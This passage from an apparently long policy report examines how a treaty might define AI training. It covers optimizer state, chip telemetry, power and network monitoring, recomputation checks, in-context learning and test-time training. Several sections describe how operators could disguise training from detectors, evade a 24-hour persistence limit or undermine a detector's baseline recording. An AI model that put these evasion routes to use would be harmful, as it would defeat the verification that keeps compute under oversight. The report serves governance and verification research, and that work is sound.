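The test can also count archived checkpoints as training when no one is training a model. A company that stopped its training runs on the day a treaty took effect would still have checkpoints containing optimizer state on its disks. If holding that state counted as training, the company would be breaking the treaty until it deleted the checkpoints, and so would a university that had downloaded a similar published checkpoint.

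Researchers can have reasons other than training to keep optimizer state. *Spectral Scaling Laws of Muon* analyses the averages in models with up to 2.8 billion weights to work out how accurately Muon must perform its calculation in larger ones. Kingma and Ba point out that v approximates part of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight. This can help a researcher decide which weights to remove or protect. A researcher can even build up m and v with the learning rate set to zero, which leaves the weights unchanged.

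The size of the optimizer state is also a poor measure of the amount of training, because it depends on the number of weights being trained, not the number of steps. For a 70-billion-weight model, Adam creates 560 gigabytes of state whether it runs for one step or over 15 trillion tokens. If a developer freezes the model and trains only added weights equal to 1% of the original number, the state shrinks to 5.6 gigabytes, however long the run lasts. A threshold based on the size of the state would therefore miss some large runs and include some trivial ones.

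### Evidence, or a duty to keep records?

Optimizer state would make a bad definition of training, but it is useful as evidence. If inspectors find fresh state for all of a model's weights in a data centre that a company has declared inference-only, the company should have to explain it. If they find none, they learn much less, because the company may have used a stateless method or deleted the state before they arrived.

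A developer loses little by deleting optimizer state. The experiments with resets show that a run can lose its averages repeatedly and end with a lower loss. In *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026), researchers trained small models with Muon, stopped, and continued from the checkpoint with AdamW, after constructing a new starting value for AdamW's average gradient. Ordering a company to destroy its optimizer state would therefore do little to stop it from resuming a forbidden run unless it also had to destroy the weights.

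Optimizer state is most useful as part of a record-keeping requirement. A treaty could require anyone conducting a permitted run above a certain size to save checkpoints at set intervals, with everything needed to resume the run exactly. This wording would work for any optimizer. A developer using Adam would have to save both averages, one using Muon would save a single average for most weights, and one using a stateless method would save only the weights, the step number and similar details.

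Inspectors could load one checkpoint, repeat the next 1,000 steps on the declared data, and compare the result with the developer's record. Shavit's design for verifying training rules relies on this kind of repetition. Inspectors would need the optimizer state, because without it the repeated steps would differ from the originals even if the developer had been honest. Repeating 1,000 steps out of 200,000 would take about 0.5% of the original compute. The comparison is easiest when the software gives identical results every time, but large training systems often don't. *DeepSeek-V4* describes software that makes training bit-for-bit repeatable with little loss of speed, so exact repetition is feasible even for very large models.

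Storage would not be a serious obstacle. For a model with 1.6 trillion weights trained with Muon, a 32-bit master copy and one 32-bit average come to about 13 terabytes. A hundred such checkpoints would take 1.3 petabytes, compared with the 110 petabytes that Google DeepMind stored for Gemma Scope 2.

A duty to keep records still needs a definition of training to determine which runs it covers. The weight-change rule can provide one without referring to optimizer state. The duty would not reveal a secret run, because a company that hides its training will not hand over the checkpoints. But it would make a declared run harder to misreport, and a treaty could treat missing checkpoints as a violation in themselves, so that inspectors would not have to prove what the company had deleted.

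## What can an inspector observe of these mechanisms?

Inspectors looking for an undeclared training run can only measure its physical effects, because no instrument measures training directly. The extra arithmetic of the backward pass changes the pattern of power use. Optimizer state takes up memory. Copies of a model on different machines exchange gradients, which creates network traffic. Inspectors can also recompute a sample of a company's declared work and compare the outputs. All of this evidence is indirect, and most of it depends on developers training in the usual way.

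### Counters on the chip

Nvidia's GPUs have built-in counters that software can read without slowing the chip or seeing the model. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine of them once a second. These nine track power, temperature, two clock speeds, how busy the processor and memory are, how much memory is in use, and how fast data enters and leaves the chip.

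The researchers recorded 1,404 runs on nine GPU models, from a laptop chip to the B200, a recent data-centre chip. Of these, 867 were training runs, 421 of which the researchers tried to disguise. Another 352 were inference, and 185 were idle time or non-AI work such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. The researchers fitted a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell training from everything else.

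The classifier was 98.2% accurate on 30-second windows of readings. It caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. On undisguised work run on a GPU model missing from its examples, it was at least 99% accurate. The classifier needed patterns over time because the ratio of operations to bytes of memory traffic doesn't reliably separate training from other work. Of 286 inference and other non-training set-ups, 101 had about the same ratio as training, so a simple threshold would have wrongly flagged more than a third of them.

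The researchers tested the classifier on new disguises by withholding each of 20 types in turn from the examples it learned from. On machines with several GPUs, it detected 99.6% to 100% of disguised training. It did worst against evaders who had studied an earlier version of it, detecting 43% of one type of disguise and 87% of another. Once it had examples of a disguise, it caught every case. The results for several GPUs matter most for a treaty, but the largest machine in the study had only eight.

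The runs included no attribution work and no gradient-free training, so the 98.2% figure doesn't cover the cases on which the legal definitions disagree. Computing influence functions uses the same forward and backward passes as training, so the classifier might flag such a study as training even though it changes no weights. It might also mistake an evolution strategy, which consists mostly of forward passes, for inference. Rahman and Tajdari argue that energy use limits how well anyone can hide training, since processing a given number of tokens takes three times as much energy in training as in inference. That is roughly true of training with backward passes, but not of evolution strategies.

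### How many alarms would be real?

Most of what a monitor sees will not be training, so even a false-positive rate of 3.06% can produce more false alarms than real ones. If inspectors check 10,000 windows of readings and 100 of them (1%) contain training, the classifier flags about 99 of those 100 and about 303 of the other 9,900. Only about 25% of the 402 alarms are real. If training makes up 0.1% of windows, that share falls to about 3%.

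In the researchers' data, 97% of alarms were real, but more than 60% of the runs were training. In a data centre that had stopped training, every alarm would be false. Each chip has 2,880 half-minute windows a day, so at the measured false-alarm rate it would produce 88 false alarms daily.

Inspectors can reduce the number of false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, though they would then miss more training, or by waiting for several alarms in a row. If errors were independent, three consecutive false alarms would occur only about once in 35,000 tries. But they probably aren't, because a workload mistaken for training in one half-minute is likely to be mistaken for it in the next. Comparing chips may help more, because a large training run should set off alarms on thousands of chips at once, while a customer's unusual job would set them off on only a few.

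### Power measured from outside

Companies control the software that reads a chip's counters, so they could forge the readings. An inspector's own sensor avoids this problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of one H200 GPU and measured the current about ten million times a second. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models it had not been trained on. They also tested four ways of disguising training that were new to the classifier. It detected at least 99% of training under three of them and 48% to 88% under the fourth. An additional check raised detection under the fourth to at least 98%.

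The optimizer update was the most recognisable part of training. It moves a lot of data but does little arithmetic, so the chip briefly draws less power. Evolution strategies also update the weights, so a monitor that looks for this drop in power may have a better chance of detecting them than one that looks for backward passes, though neither study tested this.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tried to detect any departure from the work a company had declared. The detector learned only from recordings of permitted activity: a small model reading prompts, the same model generating text, and an idle chip. It then flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded windows of training, including training disguised in five ways. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within a day of declared activity, typically within three seconds. It raised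 one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, mostly idle time. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate a data centre with 100,000 GPUs would have more than 11,000 false alarms an hour.

This detector doesn't require anyone to anticipate every way of training, but it does need a complete and honest record of permitted work. When Kimpson left prompt reading out of the record, the detector flagged all prompt reading as undeclared. When the record came from a single session, the detector also flagged 29% of ordinary text generation on other days. If the operator trains a model while inspectors are making the recording, the detector can later miss hidden training with no sign that anything is wrong. Inspectors therefore have to supervise the recording and later run some known training to check that the detector still works.

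A meter on a whole building's power supply is easier to install than a probe on every GPU. Simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* suggest that the meter would need to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. A detector using those readings could identify at least 96% of undisguised runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. With a full day of data, it caught 87% of runs under the paper's most effective disguise, with three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days. In a small training experiment, that disguise increased the compute needed by 93%. These false-alarm rates are far more manageable than those for single chips, but no one has tested the detector on a real data centre. The detector responds to a regular cycle in power use, which bulk evaluations or a chip's own power controls can produce without any training.

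### Can power reveal how much computation took place?

A treaty that limits FLOP needs to know the amount of computation as well as its type. The total energy used gives only a rough idea, because the energy cost of an operation depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work an energy reading could leave room for:

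hidden operations ≤ [(r_high − r_low) × declared operations + E] / r_hidden

Here r_high and r_low are the most and least energy a declared operation could plausibly use, r_hidden is the least a hidden one could use, and E is the uncertainty about energy used for other things, such as cooling. Suppose a declared operation could use anything from 1 to 1.4 units of energy, a hidden one uses at least 1, and E is zero. An inspector would have to accept energy use of up to 1.4 units per declared operation. If each declared operation actually used 1 unit, the company could run up to 0.4 hidden operations for every declared one.

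For Nvidia's A100 chip, they found that hidden work could reach at most 1.16 times the machine's full declared capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work may use a faster number format. When inspectors could re-run the declared work under known conditions, and the tightest of the other restrictions studied also applied, the upper bound fell to 0.059 times that capacity.

If the same fraction, 0.059, applied to a data centre with 100,000 H100s, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, the hidden work could reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the MIRI draft's limit, in about two days. Inspectors could therefore use power readings to help decide what to investigate, but they could not enforce that limit with power readings alone.

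### Traffic between machines

When developers train a large model, they usually run many copies of it on different data and combine the gradients after each step. Copies that serve customers don't need to communicate with one another. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) estimates the difference in network traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. A full set of 16-bit gradients is 1.34 terabytes, so with one step every ten seconds, each group of chips has to send and receive on the order of 100 gigabytes a second. A group of 72 GPUs serving customers, each generating 10,000 tokens a second, needs only about 1.4 megabytes a second for the text.

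In a test on two connected machines with two A100s each, traffic between the machines averaged about 1 gigabyte a second in training and 10 kilobytes a second in inference, or about 100,000 times less. The proposed limit on this traffic was 1 megabyte a second. Text and video generation stayed well below the limit, but image generation peaked at around 700 kilobytes a second. Loading a model onto the machines exceeded the limit, so inspectors would have to allow for occasional large transfers in one direction.

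A bandwidth limit can prevent training as well as detect it. One of the models in the test had 8 billion weights, so its 16-bit gradients take up 16 gigabytes. At 1 megabyte a second, sending them once would take more than four hours.

Developers already have training methods that communicate less. When Sarbakysh and Moskvin used one, total traffic fell from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitor still detected the training because the remaining traffic came in bursts of 150 to 200 megabytes a second. But average traffic during training fell from about 100,000 times that of inference to about 1,000 times, and better methods may reduce it further.

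The researchers also warn that the difference may be much smaller for reinforcement learning, which involves a lot of inference, and for fine-tuning that trains only a small share of the weights. A limit on traffic between groups of chips also does not restrict training within one group. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of 128 chips with fast links to one another and a slow link to everything else. At full speed, 128 H100s would take about three months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but nine days to reach 10²³, the MIRI draft's limit for further training of existing models. Groups small enough to make such training impractical might be too small to serve the largest models.

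### Taps and recomputation

Inspectors could record the contents of network traffic, as well as its volume, with network taps, which copy the data passing through a cable. Storing all of this data would be impractical in most places. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) estimates that a single tap close to the chips could fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, so inspectors would have to keep random samples or process the data as it arrived.

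*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes placing taps where a data centre connects to the outside world. Inspectors receive only a hash of each record, a short code calculated from the data, and the company keeps the data. Inspectors can later pick a hash and require the company to send the matching data to a secure facility, which repeats the computation and checks that the declared model gives the same output. The company can't substitute different data, because the hash would no longer match.

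Inspectors don't need to repeat much of the work. If a company has misreported a fraction p of its records, a random sample of k records will include at least one of them with probability

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With 3,200 checks, inspectors would have a 96% chance of catching a company that had misreported 0.1% of its records. The number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many records there are, so it would be the same for a small data centre and the world's largest.

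Recomputation comes closer to testing the weight-change rule than any power or traffic reading does. If a sample of a service's outputs matches the declared weights on both Monday and Friday, the company has not been serving a retrained model in between. This holds for any training method, including evolution strategies. The check would not reveal a second copy of the model being trained on other chips. Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that taps at the edge of a data centre aim to stop the results of hidden work from leaving, but don't directly stop the work itself. Recomputed outputs, like repeated training steps, may also not match exactly even when the company is honest.

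Inspectors would therefore need to account for the rest of the computing power. If declared work uses nearly all of a data centre's chip-hours, few are left for undeclared training. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that taps that can send data into a cluster might also check that most of its memory holds particular data, such as the declared weights. Memory filled this way would have little room for optimizer state or a second model.

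### Testing a machine that nobody trusts

*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) considers what inspectors could learn remotely if a company might have altered both the GPU and the computer that controls it. The inspectors send the GPU puzzles and time its answers, which take longer if the chip is also doing other work. On an Nvidia T4, an older and less powerful chip, answers took longer when a language model with about a billion weights was running at the same time, and longer still with a 7-billion-weight model. Both models were doing inference, so the delays showed only that the chip was busy.

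A second kind of puzzle tests memory. Inspectors load a large block of random data into the GPU's memory, then at unpredictable times send a question that requires looking up many parts of the block. If the company has moved the block elsewhere to make room for a model, the answer arrives late. The test could help show that a chip has remained idle, but it would be much less useful for a chip serving customers, because it can't distinguish training from other uses of memory. The researchers describe their measurements as indicators, not proof.

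### Access and tamper-proofing

| Method | Access and protection it needs | What an alarm indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Counters on the chip | Hardware that prevents forged readings, signed transmission, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring software | The activity resembles known training |
| Current probe | A sealed probe on each GPU's power cables, and probably a continuous presence on site | The activity resembles training or differs from the declared work |
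| Building power meter | A sealed meter on the incoming supply | Power use has a regular cycle like that of training |
| Bandwidth limit | Control of every link between groups of chips, using equipment the company can't alter | Machines are exchanging more data than inference needs |
| Taps and recomputation | Taps on every cable, a company archive of the data, and a secure facility that both sides trust | The records don't match the declaration |
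| Puzzles | A network connection and test data loaded in advance | The chip is busy or its memory is in use |

None of these methods is ready for use between rival states. Kimpson and colleagues note that on-chip methods rely on tamper-resistant counters and verified monitoring software that don't yet exist. The interconnect prototype runs entirely on the company's own machines, and its developers call it "trivially spoofable". Outside sensors avoid most of these problems but require physical access. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls the shared facility needed for recomputation "a tall order".

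Most proposals therefore depend heavily on people. *How to Catch a GPU* compares eight proposals for international agreements. Seven include inspectors on site, five include limits on bandwidth or communication delays, and three include re-running declared work. Where monitoring leaves doubt, inspectors can have chips switched off and check that they stay off. Switching chips off works for any definition of training, but it also stops the inference that the treaty is supposed to allow.

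### Signals tied to one way of training

A definition of training based on one of these signals, such as heavy traffic between machines, would depend on methods that developers are already changing. The low-communication run trained the same model with a hundredth of the traffic.

The signals also don't match the legal definitions. In some of Kimpson's runs, the software calculated updates and discarded them all, so the model never changed. The detector flagged all of these runs, just as it flagged real training, but they would not count as training under the weight-change rule. Evolution strategies would count under that rule, but the detector might not flag them.

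As with optimizer state, a treaty can use these signals as evidence without including them in the definition. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which prompts an investigation but doesn't establish a violation. After an alarm, inspectors could ask for logs and weights or re-run the work. A technical body could update the list of signals as training methods change, without amending the treaty.

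The treaty could also require companies to declare all the work on their chips and make undeclared work a violation in itself. Inspectors who found an undeclared evolution strategy would then not have to prove that it was training. This rule would burden ordinary services, which often change models and software. With a detector like Kimpson's, a company might need inspectors to record each new kind of work before that work could begin.

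## Does learning from a prompt count, and must a change last to count as training?

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. Given "1 → 2, 2 → 4, 3 →", a good model answers 6 without being told to double the numbers. In-context learning leaves the stored weights unchanged, so it counts as inference under the weight-change rule.

Some researchers argue that in-context learning is a form of optimization, because the arithmetic can match that of training a small model on the prompt's examples. Others have built models that update some of their weights as they read. A treaty that counts both as training may cover much of ordinary AI use. A persistence test is meant to avoid this by counting a change as training only if it outlasts the session (one conversation or task) in which it was made. The idea is useful, but a company can easily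 evade the test if it is just a time limit.

### One attention layer as one training step

In attention, the software calculates a query, a key and a value for each token, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the other tokens' keys, and the better the match, the more of that token's value it adds to the current token. Standard attention first uses a function called softmax to convert the match scores into positive shares that add up to 1. Linear attention uses the raw scores instead.

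Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a linear attention layer can reproduce one step of gradient descent exactly. In the doubling example, suppose a developer trains a model with one weight, y = Wx, on the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), starting from W = 0. With the loss

L(W) = (1/2N) × Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

where N is the number of examples, the gradient is ½ × [(0 − 2) × 1 + (0 − 4) × 2] = −5. With a learning rate of 0.4, W rises from 0 to 2, and the model predicts 6 for an input of 3.

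Linear attention can reach 6 without calculating W. It multiplies the new input, 3, by each example's input to get match scores of 3 and 6. It then multiplies these scores by the examples' answers, 2 and 4, and adds the results to get 30. Multiplying 30 by 0.2, the learning rate divided by N, gives 6.

The same thing works for vectors and any starting weights W₀. One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by

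ΔW = −(η/N) × Σ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ

and so changes the prediction for a new input x by

ΔWx = −(η/N) × Σ (W₀xᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢᵀx)

The second formula has the form of linear attention, with x as the query, each xᵢ as a key and each W₀xᵢ − yᵢ as a value. Von Oswald and colleagues chose weights for the layer that produce exactly these quantities from tokens containing x and y. For the new input, the slot for the answer starts at −W₀x. The layer adds −ΔWx, so the slot ends at −(W₀ + ΔW)x, and reversing the sign gives the trained model's prediction. More layers can carry out more steps of gradient descent.

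Von Oswald and colleagues also trained single linear attention layers on random regression problems, and the layers learned weights that matched the construction after rescaling. A single layer with softmax could not match gradient descent, although two attention heads together could approximate it. They expected their findings to explain only a limited part of what larger models do.

A transformer, the standard design for language models, may learn from a prompt by a method other than gradient descent. In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer can perform either a step of gradient descent or one of ridge regression, which solves for the best weights directly. They then trained a 16-layer transformer on noise-free problems with eight unknowns. Its predictions agreed closely with the exact least-squares solution,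 and much less with one step of gradient descent. This model's in-context learning might therefore count as training under a definition that covers all optimization but not under one limited to gradients.

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, tested the idea on language models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. They rewrote attention to the prompt's examples as a change to the weights, again by leaving out softmax, and compared in-context learning with fine-tuning on the same examples. In-context learning corrected more than 85% of the answers that fine-tuning corrected. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in-context learning was usually much more accurate than fine-tuning and would have got many of those answers right anyway. On one sentiment task, the smaller model got 91.8% of them right using in-context learning, slightly below its 92.7% accuracy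 on the whole test. On most of the other tasks, the overlap was higher than accuracy alone would suggest.

### A prompt as a change to the weights

A more recent result needs neither linear attention nor specially chosen weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider an attention layer followed by an ordinary layer with a weight matrix W. Let a be the attention output for the current token without the prompt, and let δ be the difference the prompt makes to it. Removing the prompt and changing the weights by

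ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / |a|²

leaves the output exactly the same, because (W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ). The change has rank one, which means that it is a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. It is also the smallest change that makes the input to the rest of the network match. The formula requires that a is not zero. In a full transformer, which also carries each layer's input around the layer, the match needs a second adjustment, to a list of added numbers called a bias.

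Suppose the layer's weights W are (3, 1) and the prompt changes the attention output from (1, 0) to (1, 2). The layer's result rises from 3 to 5. Changing W to (5, 1) and deleting the prompt also gives 5. For the next token, suppose the prompt changes the attention output from (0, 1) to (1, 1). The equivalent weights for that token are (3, 4). Because the equivalent weights differ from token to token, the model has not "learned" a single set of new weights from the prompt, and a thousand-token reply corresponds to a thousand different sets of changes.

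Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues extended the result to the designs behind models such as Gemma and Llama in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025). They tested versions of Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion weights by removing the prompt and recalculating the equivalent weights for every token. The output probabilities were nearly the same as with the prompt.

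The equivalence is therefore real, but it is a poor basis for a legal definition. Dherin and colleagues stress that the hardware never computes the weight change. Their formula also holds for a network with random weights reading any text, so it cannot by itself distinguish learning from any other effect of a prompt. They describe the changes as a form of gradient descent but point out that any sequence of additive changes can be written that way if the loss is chosen to fit. Their evidence that the changes resemble learning comes from experiments on linear regression, where the changes lowered the loss similarly to fine-tuning and pointed in similar directions.

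### Do real models learn this way?

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) distinguishes the claim that some set of weights would make a transformer perform gradient descent on its prompt from the claim that models pretrained on ordinary text have such weights. The constructions prove only the first claim, and the experiments that support them mostly used models trained specifically on regression problems.

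For a model of LLaMA-7B's dimensions, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would need some matrices to be more than 99.99% zeros, but the real matrices are far less sparse. The construction also needs a scaling factor that depends on the number of examples in the prompt, with no explanation of how a model would learn to adjust it.

Shen and colleagues also tested whether the order of the examples matters. Ordinary gradient descent on a batch gives the same result in any order. When they gave LLaMA-7B eight examples in a prompt, in ten different orders, its output probabilities varied substantially, and by more than when they fine-tuned it on the examples one at a time. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis, though they conceded that a more limited version might be true. Their objection applies to the claim about gradient descent, but not to Dherin and colleagues'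 formula, which is an algebraic identity.

Newer work suggests that in-context learning involves several mechanisms. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from a fixed set of random processes. When the set was small, the network learned to recognise which process had produced a sequence and recall its rules, and it failed on unfamiliar processes. When the set was large, the network instead counted which states followed which in the prompt, which also worked on new processes. The two abilities used different circuits, and only the second looks much like learning something new.

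Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, taught artificial languages to 18 open models through fine-tuning and in-context learning, using the same examples for both. Fine-tuning usually worked better on new sentences from the same language, and the two methods worked equally well on related languages. Models assigned similar probabilities to sentences under both methods when they had only partly learned a language, but the probabilities diverged as they learned more. In-context learning can therefore substitute for some training, but the evidence doesn't support treating it as the same process.

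### Models that update weights while they read

In test-time training, the gradient steps really happen. The model has a large set of slow weights, which stay fixed during use, and a smaller set of fast weights, which serve as its memory of the current text. For each token, or each block of tokens, the software calculates a key k and a value v, and updates the fast weights W so that they produce v when given k:

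W ← W − η∇L(f(k; W), v)

Here f is the small network that the fast weights define and L is a loss. If W is a single number starting at 0, k is 2, v is 6 and the loss is ½(Wk − v)², the gradient is −12. A gradient step with a learning rate of 0.25 moves W to 3, so a later query of 2 retrieves 6. *Rethinking Expressivity and Efficiency in Test-Time Training* (2026) calls this step the "training" stage, although it happens every time the model reads a text.

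Early versions of test-time training used special layers that had to be trained from scratch. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?*, Saka (2026) places Titans in this group because its memory module learns an update rule during pretraining. Later methods need fewer new parts. In-Place TTT, for example, writes rank-one changes directly into weight matrices the model already has, according to *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction* (2026). The chip calculates and applies these changes, whereas Dherin and colleagues used rank-one changes only to describe a forward pass.

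Some of these systems also have other features that earlier sections considered as signs of training. *Universal Test-Time Training* (2026) describes language models that use momentum and the Muon optimizer during inference, so they hold optimizer state while serving users. *MoNe* (2026) calculates each layer's update from that layer's own forward pass. It uses gradients without a backward pass through the network, much like the local training methods described earlier.

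Saka measured how much gradient steps can improve models not designed for them. After each block of 128 tokens, the software took one gradient step on some of the weights in the last quarter of the model's layers. It restored the original weights at the end of each document. On books, this lowered the loss of three models with standard attention by 5% to 8%. One of them did better with gradient steps and a 2,000-token window than with fixed weights and 32,000 tokens of context. Processing took 34% to 49% longer.

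The gains were mainly in style and vocabulary. On eight tests that required information from earlier in a document, cutting the text to a short window lowered the fixed model's scores by 6 to 50 percentage points, and updating the weights on the full document reversed none of that drop. Saka notes that models trained to use their updates, including In-Place TTT, reportedly retrieve information better after tens of billions of tokens of extra training.

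Saka also tested models that use linear attention in three of every four blocks, including Qwen3.8-27B, and found gains of less than 1%. The gains are probably small because the linear-attention blocks already do test-time training in effect, which matters for a legal definition. These blocks keep a matrix of fast weights, W, and update it by a "delta rule", which is a step of gradient descent on the squared error between Wk and v, with a gate that fades older contents.

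Even basic linear attention can be described this way. Its memory after several tokens is the sum of each value multiplied by its key, Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ. Gradient descent on the simpler loss −vᵀWk adds the same terms. An engineer could therefore correctly describe the operation as either updating a cache or training a small network.

### Two definitions that fail

A treaty that defined training as any optimization process could cover every long prompt. A narrower rule that counted only gradient steps the hardware actually performs would still cover ordinary use of Qwen3.8. The MIRI draft would probably count fast weights as parameters, and it excludes prompting only in a separate definition that doesn't settle the matter. Size thresholds would exempt a single conversation, but a service running Qwen3.8-27B would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after about 19 trillion tokens if it counted as one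 run.

A definition based only on the stored model file would instead miss learning that is saved elsewhere. A company could leave that file untouched, save the fast weights separately, and load them the next day. An inspector who compared Monday's model file with Friday's would find no difference, even though the system had been learning all week. The same problem arises with soft prompts and adapters (small sets of added weights) if a company keeps them in their own files.

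| Activity | Does the hardware take gradient steps? | Does the main model file change? | Does anything outlast the session? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples in a prompt, standard attention | No | No | No |
| Linear attention with a delta rule | Yes, in effect | No | No |
| Test-time training, then a reset | Yes | No | No |
| Test-time training, with the fast weights saved separately | Yes | No | Yes |
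| Ordinary fine-tuning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Notes that a model saves as text | No | No | Yes |

The last column comes closest to separating use from training. *Universal Test-Time Training* resets the fast weights to a fixed starting point between sequences, so nothing a model learns from one customer's document carries over to the next. Under a persistence test, this would be inference, but it would be training if the company kept the updated fast weights.

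### What must last, and for how long?

A rule that counted only changes to the original weights would not cover the saved fast weights, while one that counted all saved information would also cover chat histories and the caches that services keep to avoid processing the same long prompt twice. An attention cache and a set of fast weights are hard to tell apart in principle, since both are numbers that the unchanged slow weights produced from some text.

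An attention cache grows with the text, so available memory eventually limits how much it can absorb. Test-time training instead compresses the text into a memory of fixed size, as *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) explains. The software can keep updating this memory indefinitely, although a small one will lose older information.

A company could evade a time limit, though such a rule looks simpler. If a treaty counted a change as training once it had lasted more than 24 hours, a company could save the fast weights after 23 hours, delete the working copy and load the saved one into a new session. If the rule also covered saved copies, the company could keep updating the weights so that no version lasted a full day. Each set of weights in ordinary training also lasts only until the next step, but it matters because the next step builds on it.

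A time limit would also exempt some very large runs. At full speed, 100,000 H100s can perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in a day, more than eight times the MIRI draft's limit. A company could train a model, use it for a few hours to design a better one, and delete it before the deadline. The law would not count this as training, even though the model was dangerous while it existed.

Temporary learning can also become permanent by another route. Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues (2025), in *Transmuting prompts into weights*, run a model on a set of examples with and without an instruction. For each example they record the attention output without the instruction, aᵢ, and the difference the instruction makes, δᵢ. They then find the single matrix M that minimises

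Σ |Maᵢ − Wδᵢ|²

and add it to W. This replaces the different weight change for each token with one reusable change, and it takes only forward passes and a least-squares calculation.

On a version of Gemma 3 with a billion weights, the altered model scored 100% at adding and multiplying numbers without being given the instruction. It was less reliable with facts, scoring 47.6% on countries' capitals, compared with 79.0% for the original model with the full prompt. When the researchers taught it 32 invented word pairs, it recalled 91% of them, but recall fell sharply when they rephrased the questions. A single fixed change can only approximate what a prompt does, because the change needed to match the prompt exactly differs from token to token.

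Saka used ordinary training to make a model's conclusion permanent. The model asked questions until it had identified one of 24 hidden rules about sets of three numbers. Saka then trained an adapter to make the model judge new cases as it did when the rule was in its prompt. Across 100 games, two models scored 0.83 and 0.88 without the rule in the prompt, compared with 0.84 and 0.88 with it, and their scores on a mathematics test did not change. Training directly on the text of new facts worked much worse. Recall was 30%, compared with 80% when the facts were in the prompt, and the training lowered mathematics scores by 36 to 38 points.

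The weight-change rule already covers both methods because each optimizes weights. A persistence test should therefore cover the step that makes the learning last, even if the session that produced the learning was exempt.

### Carry-over instead of a time limit

A better persistence test would count an update as training if a later session starts from its result, however short the sessions are. It would apply to any saved numbers that an optimization procedure produced and that change how the model processes later inputs, including fast weights, adapters and soft prompts. Saving and reloading those numbers would then be evidence of training.

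Carry-over would also determine which computation counts toward the same run. Updating all the weights of a 70-billion-weight model on a 32,000-token document takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If the software resets the weights after each document, each document is a separate, very small run. If it carries the weights forward, the documents form one run, which would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training after about 7.4 million documents. A company that kept separate fast weights for each customer would have many small runs, but it would have to add up their compute if it merged the weights.

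The test would still need a limit on computation within a session, because a company could otherwise avoid it by never ending the session, so that nothing carried over. The draft's 10²² FLOP threshold could serve as this limit. A 70-billion-weight model would reach it after updating all its weights on about 24 billion tokens, far more than any ordinary conversation. The limit would also cover the model that a company trained and deleted within a day.

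It would be easier for inspectors to check whether learning carries over between sessions than to detect individual gradient steps. A company would declare everything its software loads at the start of a session, including the starting values of any fast weights, and give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of each file. Inspectors could then replay a sample of sessions from the declared starting point. If the company had secretly loaded what the model learned earlier, the outputs should differ from the recorded ones. This check would require a full record of each sampled session, including customers' text, and, as with other recomputation, the results may not match exactly even when the starting point is the same.

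*MoNe* shows why the check has to cover the starting state. It builds its memory with gradient steps, then answers questions in a separate phase without changing any weights. An inspector who watched just the second phase would see only forward passes.

The test still does not cover plain text. A model can improve by writing notes about what worked and reading them in its next session, with only the text saved. In Saka's experiments, text in the prompt preserved information from a document much better than updated weights did, so this exception could matter more than the fast weights that the test would cover. A treaty would probably still have to allow it, because a rule that counted saved notes as training would also cover a folder of ordinary documents.

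## Can training be defined by how far it lowers a model's loss?

A loss test would define training as any process that lowers a model's loss on agreed reference data by more than a stated amount. The test would apply the same way whether a company uses backward passes, an evolution strategy or saved fast weights, because a model that has learned to predict text better will have a lower loss on that text.

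People have taken this idea seriously since November 2026, when OpenAI published its own loss figures and proposed using such figures to limit AI development. Loss has advantages over an operation count for measuring how strong a pretrained model is, but it is a poor way to define training, mainly because reinforcement learning can make a model far more capable without changing its loss.

### Loss and perplexity

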